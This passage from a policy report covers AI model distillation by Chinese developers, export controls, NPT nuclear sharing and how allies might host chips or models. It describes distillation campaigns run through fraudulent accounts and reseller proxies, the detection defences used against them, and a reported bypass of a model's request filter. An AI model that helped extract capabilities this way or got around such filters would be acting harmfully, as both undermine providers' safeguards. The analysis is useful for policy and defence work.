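The ministry is right that the technique is standard. Anthropic says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It objects to fraudulent accounts and to copying without permission. The charge of double standards also has some force, because music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence. One of the cases covers more than 20,000 songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic argues that its use was fair. Even if it loses, that would not excuse anyone for using stolen credit cards to access Claude.

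Washington and Chinese developers disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The question remains open because nobody on either side has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without outputs from American models. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped either, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of routine ones.

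Anthropic's new defences might provide some evidence of how much distillation matters. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace after their developers lose most of their access to Claude's reasoning, distillation probably mattered less than US officials think. But a slowdown would be hard to attribute to the defences, because the restrictions on chip rental began only a month later.

If distillation works well, it may weaken the case for chip controls, because Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models trained on better chips. Anthropic replies that distilling at scale takes advanced chips, and that people who credit Chinese ingenuity for the results underestimate the controls. Both arguments can be right, since chip controls may slow a distiller down while still leaving it far ahead of where it would be without distillation.

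### Resellers and bans based on ownership

Chinese customers were buying access to American models through intermediaries well before these accusations. In April 2024 Sichuan University issued a tender for 40 million tokens from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for a generative AI platform. A local company, Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology, became the supplier, according to Tom's Hardware. The university had no direct dealings with OpenAI, and Microsoft's policies governed the service. Nothing in the tender suggests distillation, and 40 million tokens is far fewer than the billions in the advisory. But the documents show that a customer in China could openly use a middleman to buy access that OpenAI did not sell it directly.

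The market has since grown less open. Chinese developers use proxy services known as "transfer stations", which resell access to American models. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, these services get around American companies' regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, or use logins stolen from legitimate companies. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

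Some resellers also secretly save their customers' conversations and sell the transcripts. A Chinese developer that buys these transcripts doesn't need an account. Anthropic can ban the reseller, but the ban doesn't delete the transcripts already saved.

Anthropic refuses to sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. This resembles the headquarters test for chips, except that it is the company's own policy. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can't get around the ban by giving its local address. But an independent Singapore firm can still open an account and pass Claude's answers to a Chinese company, much as it could buy chips and rent them out. Anthropic then has to find out who is behind a customer that may never meet its staff, without the delivery address a chip seller would have.

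### When an answer is itself controlled

Distillation mostly uses answers that are harmless on their own, such as working code or a solved mathematics problem. These probably don't count as controlled technology under the EAR, although a single answer can count if it contains, say, the technical details of a missile guidance system. The export rules may therefore leave out the millions of ordinary answers that together teach a rival model to program.

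Just Security's argument that the developer exports such an answer relies on the EAR's definition of an exporter as whoever in the United States has the power to "determine and control" what leaves the country. If an American reseller asks the question and forwards the answer to Shanghai, however, the reseller has probably made the export. If the reseller is in Singapore, the developer has made the first export and the reseller may have made a reexport.

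The developer could reply that the EAR exclude published technology. That defence works when the model repeats a textbook, but less well when it combines scattered facts into new instructions. Giving the answer to one user doesn't publish it, even if anyone could have asked the same question. The State Department's rules for military items have a narrower exclusion, so information that the EAR exclude because it is published may still need a licence under those rules.

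Developers face the same problem with foreign employees, who may use more capable internal models with fewer safeguards. Just Security recommends that developers adopt the plans universities and defence companies already use for controlled technology, which include staff screening and records of what each person accessed. These plans would be much harder to apply to public users. The agencies have given developers no authoritative guidance on outputs. If they imposed a strict rule, foreign users could switch to Chinese models.

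### What the remedies cost lawful users

Contract terms are the easiest remedy to put in place. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. But the terms bind only people who accept them, so they don't bind a buyer of stolen transcripts, and an American company would struggle to enforce them in China. They also restrict honest customers who want to train a small model on answers they paid for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that distillation also has good uses, which makes it hard to restrict only the bad ones.

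Better identity checks would make fraudulent accounts more expensive to create. Anthropic has tightened its checks for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, which distillers impersonated most often. But these groups include many of the lawful users with the least time or money for paperwork, and the checks may still accept a stolen identity.

Rate limits have a similar problem. The Alibaba-linked campaign ran for 45 days, so its average was:

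- 28.8 million exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts = 1,152 per account
- 1,152 ÷ 45 days = about 26 per account per day

Fewer accounts were probably active at once, so the true rate per account was higher. But an office worker can easily send 26 messages a day, and a limit that low would make the product useless. Providers therefore have to look for coordination across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists round-the-clock use among the warning signs, though a legitimate company's software may also run all night.

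The agencies also advise providers to give suspected distillers altered answers or switch them to a weaker model, in either case without telling them. This makes the answers less useful to distillers, but it is also the remedy most likely to hurt innocent customers, who would receive worse answers and would not know to appeal.

In October Anthropic reported that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning distillers extracted by 90 to 99 per cent. The defences wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of use, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to requests, a company that sends 100,000 a day could have nearly 100 blocked by mistake. Since September Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests. It now limits how developers can edit earlier parts of a conversation that contains Claude's reasoning, though it admits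 such edits have legitimate uses. The reduction is impressive if it lasts, but it covers reasoning taken directly from Claude, not final answers or what distillers get from other companies.

New legislation could add penalties that a provider can't impose. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports a House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and also supports putting developers responsible for distillation on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that such listings are "on the table", but Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes that by mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation. Listing a developer probably wouldn't stop the distillation, since Zhipu was already on the list and, according to the advisory, still collected billions of tokens from American models.

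Anthropic has asked Congress to make it easier for American developers to share information about attacks, because it thinks antitrust rules hinder this. Sharing would do little harm to lawful users if it were limited to technical signs of fraud, but more if developers shared customers' identities and one company's mistaken ban spread to the rest. Congress also needs to define what it is prohibiting. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced in October, would give the standards agency NIST 180 days to work with companies on a definition of distillation attacks and on voluntary standards, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026). A definition based on fraudulent access would exclude a university researcher who trains a small model on a few thousand answers from a paid account. To cover the trade in transcripts, it would also have to include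 companies that knowingly buy transcripts someone else obtained by fraud.

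## Nuclear sharing and the ban on transferring nuclear weapons

Chinese companies that rent chips or distil models are working around a government that wants to stop them. But a government that has promised not to transfer a capability may itself want to share it with an ally. It can keep formal possession while the ally prepares to use the capability, which could work for chips and AI models too. The United States has done this with nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954, long before the treaty that bans their transfer, and Russia says it now does the same in Belarus. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty allows this arrangement.

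### What the treaty prohibits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All five had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

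Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring to anyone nuclear weapons "or control over such weapons or explosive devices directly, or indirectly". It also bars them from assisting, encouraging or inducing a non-nuclear state to acquire the weapons or control over them. Under Article II, non-nuclear states may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them, make the weapons, or seek help in making them.

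The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state, but not "transfer" or "control". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025) shows how much the treaty's reach depends on the way these two words are read. One dictionary sense of "transfer" is to convey something from one place to another, so flying an American bomb to a base in Germany would be a transfer. Another is to hand over possession or control, and in that sense the flight is not a transfer as long as Americans keep the bomb. "Control" is also ambiguous, because it can mean full power over something or just a restraining influence.

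### How NATO shares nuclear weapons

The United States keeps an estimated 100 B61 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, according to Majnemer (2025). The number of American nuclear weapons in Europe peaked at 7,300 in 1971 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021).

In peacetime the bombs stay in underground vaults at the host countries' air bases, under American custody. Each bomb has a coded lock, called a Permissive Action Link, and only Americans hold the codes. The hosts supply aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional bombs, and train their own crews for nuclear missions. *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2023) counts seven NATO members that contribute such aircraft. All the allies except France discuss nuclear policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group.

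In a war, the United States could release the bombs for use, and a Belgian or German pilot could then take off with one. People often call this a dual-key system. The American key is the authority to use the bomb, while the host's key is only the power to veto a nuclear attack from its territory. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Steadfast Noon Exercise And Nuclear Modernization in Europe*, it is doubtful that the planning group's members would ever agree to use the bombs unless someone had first attacked NATO territory with nuclear weapons.

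### The argument that sharing is legal

The United States set out its position in April 1967, in written answers to questions from its allies. The argument has four steps:

1. The treaty deals only with what it prohibits. It prohibits transferring bombs and warheads, so an ally may still own aircraft designed to carry them.
2. Bombs on allied soil are not transferred if the United States continues to own and control them.
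3. Allies may consult and plan together, provided that no weapons, and no control over them, change hands.
4. An ally might gain control after a decision to go to war, but by then the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

The United States sent this interpretation to the Soviets the same month. It had also worked out its interpretations with its NATO allies and reportedly shared them with "key delegations" at the negotiations, all before any country signed the treaty. The Soviets did not object. An American briefing paper of March 1967, held by the National Security Archive, predicted this response, stating that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but could not be expected to endorse NATO's arrangements publicly.

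During the talks, the United States gave up the option of a multilateral force, in which NATO members would have jointly commanded nuclear weapons. Moscow had strongly opposed such a force, so this concession makes it more plausible that the Soviets knowingly tolerated the remaining nuclear-sharing arrangements.

Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, uses this history to argue that nuclear sharing is legal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a word takes a "special meaning" if the parties intended one. Colangelo argues that the two principal negotiators gave "transfer" and "control" a special meaning that excludes nuclear sharing, and that the Soviet Union acquiesced to that meaning by staying silent when it had good reason to object. Colangelo adds that sharing serves the treaty's purpose, since an ally under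 American protection has less reason to build its own bomb.

### The objections

The claim about war looks weakest. Article X lets a state leave the treaty if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only with three months' notice. States would have much less need for this procedure if the treaty lapsed whenever war broke out. Hood also cites the parties' 1985 joint declaration that observing Articles I and II was central to preventing proliferation "under any circumstances". The American reading also ties the end of the ban to a decision to go to war, which would let the state that wants to hand over a weapon decide when the ban ends.

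NATO could drop the claim about war and argue that the United States keeps control throughout, because no ally can use a bomb until Washington authorises it. But Colangelo, who defends sharing, asks whether the allied pilot who releases the bomb doesn't have "ultimate control" over it. In its 1967 answers, the United States said that the treaty would by then have stopped applying, which suggests that something would be transferred, since otherwise it would not have needed to say so.

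Other objections concern peacetime. If the bombs, aircraft and trained pilots are all at the same base, little remains to be done before a transfer, and critics say that the word "indirectly" covers such preparation. In 2015 Russia told the other parties that NATO broke both articles by training non-nuclear allies to use the weapons and including them in planning. A defender can reply that preparing for a transfer is not the same as making one. This reply works for the first half of Article I, but less well for the second, which forbids assisting a non-nuclear state "in any way" to acquire control. If a German pilot would take control in wartime, training that pilot in peacetime looks a lot like assistance, so the case for training depends heavily on the claim about war.

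It is also unclear how many governments knew about the American interpretation. About 18 states negotiated the treaty in a committee in Geneva, and Hood found no sign in its records that the full committee discussed the interpretation. The United States published it eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. The delay was deliberate, since an American official had written in April 1968 that an earlier public discussion would not be in American interests. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing about the interpretation.

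However, some governments noticed the gap in the text without needing the secret American paper. India complained in September 1967 that the text did not address stationing weapons in other countries or training those countries' forces. Mauritius made a similar complaint about storage a year later.

The parties have argued about nuclear sharing at their five-yearly review conferences ever since. In 1975 they agreed that everyone had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, although American and Soviet weapons were openly stationed in allied countries. Colangelo says the debate grew from about 1995, but Hood finds earlier protests, including by Morocco in 1980 and by Peru and Sri Lanka in 1985. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called nuclear sharing a clear violation. These protests make it hard to claim that the parties have since agreed on the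 American reading, though they are weaker evidence of what the words meant in 1968.

The latest NPT review conference did not settle the matter either. It ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to the conflict over Iran.

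### Where Colangelo and Hood differ

Colangelo and Hood agree that the ordinary meanings of "transfer" and "control" are ambiguous. They disagree about what can resolve the ambiguity.

| Question | Colangelo | Hood |
|---|---|---|
| Whose understanding in 1968 matters? | Mainly that of the United States and the Soviet Union | That of all the states that negotiated the treaty |
| Did the Soviets accept the American reading? | Yes, by not objecting | Arguably, but this would not show that the others did |
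| Are stationing, training and joint planning legal? | Yes | Articles I and II do not give an answer |
| May an ally take control in wartime? | Treats this as part of the reading the Soviets accepted, without testing it against Article X | No |
| Is Russia's deployment in Belarus legal? | Yes, if Russia keeps ultimate control | Articles I and II are unclear, but it probably breaches Article VI |

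Hood has the better argument about whose understanding of the treaty matters. Two governments can't privately settle what a treaty means for nearly 200 others, especially when one of them chose not to publish its interpretation until dozens of countries had signed.

Colangelo's evidence that the Soviets agreed is also weaker than it looks. In a telegram of January 1967, American diplomats reported that the Soviets were not enthusiastic about some American interpretations but accepted that whatever the treaty did not prohibit was permitted, which leaves open what it does prohibit. Colangelo also relies on a letter of April 1968 from Nicholas Katzenbach, the American under secretary of state, to the American defense secretary. A footnote wrongly describes the letter as passing between the American and Soviet governments. Because it was not sent to the Soviets, the letter itself could not have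 prompted them to object. Katzenbach did say that Washington had warned them of "a very serious problem" if they officially opposed its interpretations, but he also wrote that they could not be expected to be bound by "unilateral interpretations".

On stationing alone, however, Hood's own evidence tends to support Colangelo's conclusion. The Soviet drafts would have allowed stationing if the owner kept command of the weapons, India and Mauritius thought the final text did not prevent it, and the parties raised no formal objection to it in their 1975 declaration. The evidence is much weaker for training and joint planning, and weakest for handing over a bomb in wartime.

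Hood advises opponents of sharing to rely instead on Article VI, which obliges all parties to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith. Hood argues that if NATO's members had been making steady progress towards disarmament, they would by now have begun to give up sharing, and that Russia went backwards when it began sharing. NATO can answer that the number of American weapons in Europe has fallen by more than 98 per cent since 1971, while Russia can't point to a similar reduction in Belarus.

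### Russia's deployment in Belarus

Russia repeated in August 2022 that NATO's nuclear sharing broke Articles I and II, but it was already preparing to copy the practice. In June, President Vladimir Putin had proposed converting Belarusian attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, and in March 2023 he announced that Russia would station shorter-range (tactical) nuclear weapons in Belarus. He said the Americans had done the same with their allies for decades, and that Russia would do it "without violating our obligations". Belarusian crews began training in April. In December 2023, President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said the weapons had all been delivered.

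Russia also tried to distinguish its case from NATO's by saying that it and Belarus form a "Union State" with a single territory and a common military doctrine. That argument, if it worked, would let Moscow defend its own deployment and still call NATO's illegal. But the treaty makes no exception for such unions, and Putin's comparison with NATO helps him only if NATO's practice is lawful. Colangelo concludes that the two arrangements are legal on the same terms. On those terms, Lukashenko's claim to have a veto doesn't imply a violation, since NATO's hosts have one too. But if his statement that "these are our weapons and we will use them" were true, the arrangement would violate the treaty.

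Belarus probably does not control the Oreshnik, Russia's newest missile there, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control* (Taranov, 2026) reports that the missile unit answers to Russia's strategic missile forces and that Belarus has no real say over launches or targets. When the Belarusian defence minister said his country could choose targets, the Russian state news agency TASS withdrew the statement as "erroneous". The Lithuanian intelligence service VSD also expects Russia to keep full control. If Taranov and the VSD are right, the Oreshnik is easier to defend under Articles I and II than NATO's bombs, because there is no plan for an allied crew to fire it.

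Outsiders aren't sure which Russian weapons are in Belarus. iSANS's *The Belarusian nuclear myth 2* found no evidence that nuclear weapons were there. *Oreshnik in Belarus* (2025) expressed doubt that the Oreshnik missile had gone on combat duty that December. By September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief was saying that a Russian brigade equipped with the Oreshnik was deployed in Belarus (Kyiv Independent, *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*). His claim doesn't show that the brigade has nuclear warheads.

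At a meeting to prepare for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 48 states condemned Russia's nuclear sharing with Belarus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*. A NATO government can consistently call the deployment a threat to Ukraine and its neighbours, but it can't easily call it an illegal transfer, because that would mean rejecting the interpretation of the treaty under which NATO's own nuclear sharing is legal.

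### What made the arrangement possible

The negotiators left "control" undefined partly on purpose. Hood describes how American officials looked for wording vague enough for Moscow to accept and for NATO to carry on as before. A Mexican delegate had already said in July 1966 that the whole discussion depended on this one word. The vagueness helped produce a treaty, but it also left no clear limit on how far sharing can go. In *Friendly Proliferation*, a 2026 report by the think tank CSIS, four of the 42 American experts interviewed described a possible future policy of giving allies more operational control over tactical weapons, or even the weapons themselves. Handing over the weapons in peacetime would break Article I on any of these readings, but nobody can say exactly how much operational control would break it.

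The arrangement also separates custody from use. A bomb can sit in a vault a short distance from the German aircraft meant to carry it, but Germany has no authorised way to arm it. The host has almost everything else it needs, so the coded lock enforces American custody that would otherwise rest on a promise. But the lock restrains only the ally and can't stop the United States from releasing the codes, which is the act the treaty is supposed to govern.

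Finally, no international inspector checks who controls the hosted weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency accounts for nuclear material in non-nuclear states, but a State Department history of the negotiations shows that the United States drafted the treaty's safeguards to cover "peaceful nuclear activities". The safeguards therefore don't apply to an American bomb in Belgium. American and Russian arms control agreements have not provided for such inspections either. According to the nonprofit NTI, one common definition of tactical nuclear weapons, such as these, is weapons that those agreements don't cover.

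Inspections would have forced the parties to decide what "control" means, because an inspector has to know what to look for. Without inspections, other governments have to take the owner's word or guess. For example, Taranov's evidence for Russian command in Belarus includes a video of the ceremony at which the Oreshnik unit went on duty. A Russian officer was in charge, and there were three Russian flags and one Belarusian flag.

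## Hosting chips or models for an ally

Some NATO allies host US nuclear bombs but can't use them until the United States releases them. AI allows almost the reverse, because a supplier can keep its chips or model at home and let an ally use them every day. If a rule limits only what a country possesses, the ally can stay within its limit and still get much of what the rule is supposed to withhold.

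No treaty limits countries' AI chips yet, and the United States has openly approved the largest current arrangements of this kind, so they are not evasion. But they show how countries could get around a future limit.

### Four ways to host

| Arrangement | Who has custody | Who chooses the work | Who can cut it off | Who could copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access: the ally sends requests to a model in the supplier's country | The supplier | The ally, within the supplier's rules on use | The supplier or its government | The supplier's staff, or an intruder |
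| Reserved computing: the supplier sets aside chips at home for the ally | The supplier | The ally | The supplier or its government, though the ally keeps any model it has taken home | The ally, for models it trains; perhaps the supplier too |
| Supplier-run data center: a company from the supplier's country runs a site on the ally's soil | The company, on land the ally governs | The company and its customers | Either government | The company's staff, or the ally if it seized the servers |
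| Licensed copy: an approved body in the ally's country holds the weights | The licensed body | The licensed body | The ally's government; the supplier can withhold only new versions and chips | The licensed body's staff |

Query access leaves the supplier with the most control. The supplier can log every request, refuse some of them and stop the service within hours, as Anthropic did under the government's order in June 2026. An ally's defence ministry may dislike the logging as much as the supplier's ability to cut it off, because its queries could reveal its plans.

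Reserved computing gives the ally more, since it can train its own model and take the weights home. If the supplier later withdraws the chips, only future work stops. But Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), points out that whoever controls a data center can in theory see what runs inside it. Estonia partly addresses this risk for its government databases. Since 2019 it has kept copies in a Luxembourg data center that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. An ally with reserved chips might ask for the same terms, but the supplier would then know much less about what it was hosting.

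The ally controls the land and power supply at a supplier-run data center, so it could seize the servers in a dispute. Encryption might protect the model weights but not the chips. An enemy can also end the hosting by attacking the data center. Attackers struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its zones there.

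A licensed copy of a model is the hardest to take back, because the supplier can't switch off a version it has already sent. The supplier can refuse to send the next version, which will matter more as the old one falls behind.

### A partnership that offers both queries and weights

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a joint project between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. The partners would buy the next generation of chips together, build a very large cluster in the United States and train a frontier model on it. American security agencies would protect the site. The United States would probably make the decisions after consulting the other partners, who could object or leave. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' access to the technology depended partly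 on how much they paid.

Once the partners had a model, they could share it in two ways. The project could host it centrally for users in every member country to query, which carries less risk of theft or misuse. Or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Running the model at several sites would reduce delays, and members may also want to hold their own copy.

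Belfield likens the licensed copies to low-enriched uranium that a central plant makes and ships to power stations abroad. Inspectors would monitor the licensees to make sure nobody copied the weights or trained the model further in dangerous ways. But weights don't wear out, so the supplier wouldn't have the regular leverage that comes from a power station having to reorder fuel. Low-enriched uranium also needs a lot more enrichment before it is useful in a bomb, whereas a frontier model is already finished, and removing its safeguards may take only a little extra training.

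Each licensed body would be another place to steal the model from. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet had security good enough to stop well-organised criminals, let alone a foreign state. Query access therefore seems better for the most dangerous models. Allies might still insist on weights if they paid a large share of the cost of such a cluster, which Belfield expects to be hundreds of billions of dollars.

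### The Gulf data centers

The UAE has the freest access to American chips in the Gulf. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 10 July, still requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips there unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list. The list includes Emirati government agencies and the armed forces, so Washington is not trying to keep this computing power from its ally's military. It also includes G42, the country's main AI company, G42's cloud business Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), the approval for government agencies doesn't extend to state-owned corporations or government contractors.

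The rule does not limit how many chips G42 may buy, but G42's approval is temporary. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the status of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under the rule, the two will have to apply to keep it if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then.

Nobody outside the government seems to know what becoming an American company would require. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export lawyers had never seen such a condition. It could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to American investors, or putting only the sensitive parts of the business under American control. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for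 Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, says Emirati officials have indicated that Americans would own most of the company.

Under American ownership, the company could keep its chips in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government as its main customer. The change might still matter, because American owners and directors would have to obey American courts, which would make it easier for the US government to stop the company from serving a particular customer. Re-registering the company in Delaware with the same people in charge would achieve much less.

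The approval also has limits. BIS states in the rule that being on the list doesn't override its end-use controls, so the November 2026 restriction on renting chips to Chinese companies covers G42 too. It is less clear whether the rule allows G42 to rent chips to, for example, an Indian company. The rule requires "all end users" to be on the list, but BIS has long treated a cloud customer as someone who buys a service, so the Indian company may not count as an end user of the chips.

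Saudi Arabia has a licence instead of a standing approval. In 2025 the United States let Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the same number it allowed G42 at the time. Morgan Lewis quotes the administration as saying that such Gulf licences would carry "rigorous security and reporting requirements". June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the United States can revoke the Saudi licence for a particular product or user.

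That gives Washington finer control than it has over the UAE's approved list, but the quantities are large in both cases. If each chip is a single B300 processor, with a TPP of about 54,000, 35,000 of them total 1.89 billion TPP, about 2.4 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole Tier 2 country. Humain told Semafor that it expects to need 400,000 chips over four years (*Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*).

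Much of this computing power is for foreigners, including companies from the United States, which supplies the chips. Luma AI, a Californian company that makes video models, planned to move work to Humain's chips. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a newer system that serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an expansion Humain announced in October includes 84 megawatts of capacity, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer.

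Washington's decisions also reflect factors other than the risk that chips will leak to China. BIS cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran among its reasons for the July rule. Democratic lawmakers have asked whether an Emirati investment of $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company played a part, and the White House denies any conflict of interest. A treaty partner would struggle to predict from the technical rules alone whom the United States would host and on what terms.

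### "Sovereign" deployments

American AI companies sell some of their foreign projects as "sovereign", which usually means that the data stays in the customer's country or under its laws. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on Microsoft's cloud technology at a German subsidiary of SAP. OpenAI is also working with Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank to build Stargate UAE, a large data center project in Abu Dhabi.

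Such projects can protect an ally's files from foreign courts and keep a service running if an undersea cable breaks. They do less to protect the ally from a US government decision. An order to OpenAI like the one Anthropic received would cover a user in Abu Dhabi whether the model ran in Texas or in a local data center.

An ally can check how sovereign a deployment is by asking whether the model would keep running if the developer stopped cooperating. If the developer's staff have to operate it, or the software needs regular permission from a server in the United States, the ally effectively has only query access to a model hosted nearby. Models with published weights would keep running, which helps explain why Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, also quoted by EnterpriseAM, lists open models among the sources of the Gulf's growing autonomy.

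### Counting one ally's chips

Suppose a treaty lets State A have 10 million advanced chips and its ally, State C, 1 million. Both have bought as many as they may, and each keeps its chips at home. A then reserves 3 million of its own for C. The result depends on how the treaty counts:

- By location, A has 10 million and C has 1 million, so both comply.
- By owner, the numbers are the same, and both comply.
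- By user, A has 7 million and C has 4 million, so C has four times its limit.

C can change the count by changing who buys the 3 million extra chips or where they go. The table gives C's total in millions of chips, including the 1 million it started with.

| What happens to the 3 million chips | By location | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reserves them at home for C | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A's company runs them in C, for C's use | 4 | 1 | 4 |
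| C's company buys them and uses them in A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C's company runs them at home for customers from A | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Counting chips by user covers every arrangement that gives C the benefit of the chips. But it misses the 3 million chips that C rents out at home, which C could take for itself by breaking its contracts. It also lets A accumulate more chips. Once C is using 3 million of A's chips, only 7 million count toward A's total, so A can buy 3 million more and have 13 million on its soil.

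Several of these patterns already exist on a smaller scale. On 23 November 2026, the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* that up to 200,000 are for data centers there that American companies own, and the rest are for Qatar's state AI company. Qatar therefore gets 300,000 chips by location but perhaps only 100,000 by owner, and nobody has published enough to count them by user. Core42, an ally's company with chips in the supplier's country, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and needs no export licence for chips that stay there. If G42 became American, its chips in Abu Dhabi would no longer count toward the UAE's total by owner.

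A treaty could close these gaps by counting each chip against every state that houses, owns or uses it. In the example, A would have 10 million chips and C 4 million. The total of 14 million is more than the 11 million chips that exist, but that doesn't matter for enforcing a limit. The main drawback is that ordinary cloud trade would use up two countries' allowances at once.

Time complicates the count as well. If C borrowed the 3 million chips for one week, they would add only about 58,000 to its average for the year. But if they are H100s and run at 40 per cent of their top speed, C could do a great deal in that week:

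- 3 million × 396 trillion = 1.19 × 10²¹ operations per second
- 1.19 × 10²¹ × 604,800 seconds = 7.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about seven times the training compute threshold at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Three million chips would not work together that efficiently in practice, but the annual average would still hide a very large training run.

Whether A and C have done anything wrong depends on why C had a limit. If the treaty exists to keep two rival alliances in balance, the reservation doesn't affect that balance, because A and C together have 11 million chips both before and after it. The treaty could even explicitly permit the deal by letting A transfer 3 million chips of its allowance to C. But if the parties wanted to keep C in particular from training powerful models, the deal defeats that purpose, even though it passes two of the three counts.

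### How far the nuclear comparison goes

For nuclear bombs, custody is a fairly good guide to who has the capability. A country that hosts American bombs gets peacetime benefits from them, including deterrence, training and a voice in NATO's planning, but it can't explode one, and no host ever has. An inspector who could confirm that the United States still held the codes would learn something important about what the host could do that day.

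Inspectors would learn much less from the same inspection of a hosted model. The weights could stay in Virginia while the ally's engineers used the model all day to write software, design equipment or look for flaws in foreign networks. Under a test of custody, the supplier would have transferred nothing. The gap between custody and benefit is much wider than in the nuclear case because the ally can benefit without waiting for a war or for anyone to release a code.

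The two arrangements also differ in what the ally keeps when they end. If the United States took its bombs home from Germany, the German air force would have aircraft and trained crews but no nuclear weapons. If it cut off an ally's access to a model, the ally would keep the software, designs and research that the model had already helped to produce.

A filter on requests is probably the nearest equivalent to the coded lock. The supplier could let the ally use a model freely for ordinary work but require separate approval for uses such as writing tools for a cyberattack. A treaty could then regulate only who may unlock the dangerous functions. This would work only as well as the filter, and the dispute over Fable 5 began when researchers reportedly got around one. The filter also wouldn't limit the military value of ordinary work such as planning supplies or repairing software.

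Belfield discusses an arrangement closer to NATO's two keys. Chips could be built not to start a large training run until every partner had approved it with a cryptographic signature, which would give each partner a veto. This suits training runs, which are rare and take months to prepare, but it would be unworkable for the millions of requests that users send to a finished model.

### Whether access keeps allies from building their own

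Defenders of hosting can argue that it reduces the number of countries that train dangerous models. An ally that can use an excellent model has less reason to spend heavily on training a worse one. If it never receives the weights, it can't lose them to a spy or pass them on. On this view, banning hosting could cause the spread of AI development that the treaty was supposed to prevent. Supporters of nuclear sharing make a similar argument about nuclear weapons.

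Belfield argues that if Washington shut its allies out, they could combine Dutch, Taiwanese and other East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from France, Canada and Scandinavia. But Belfield doubts that they would, partly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence. Threatening to do it may be more useful to the allies in bargaining than actually doing it.

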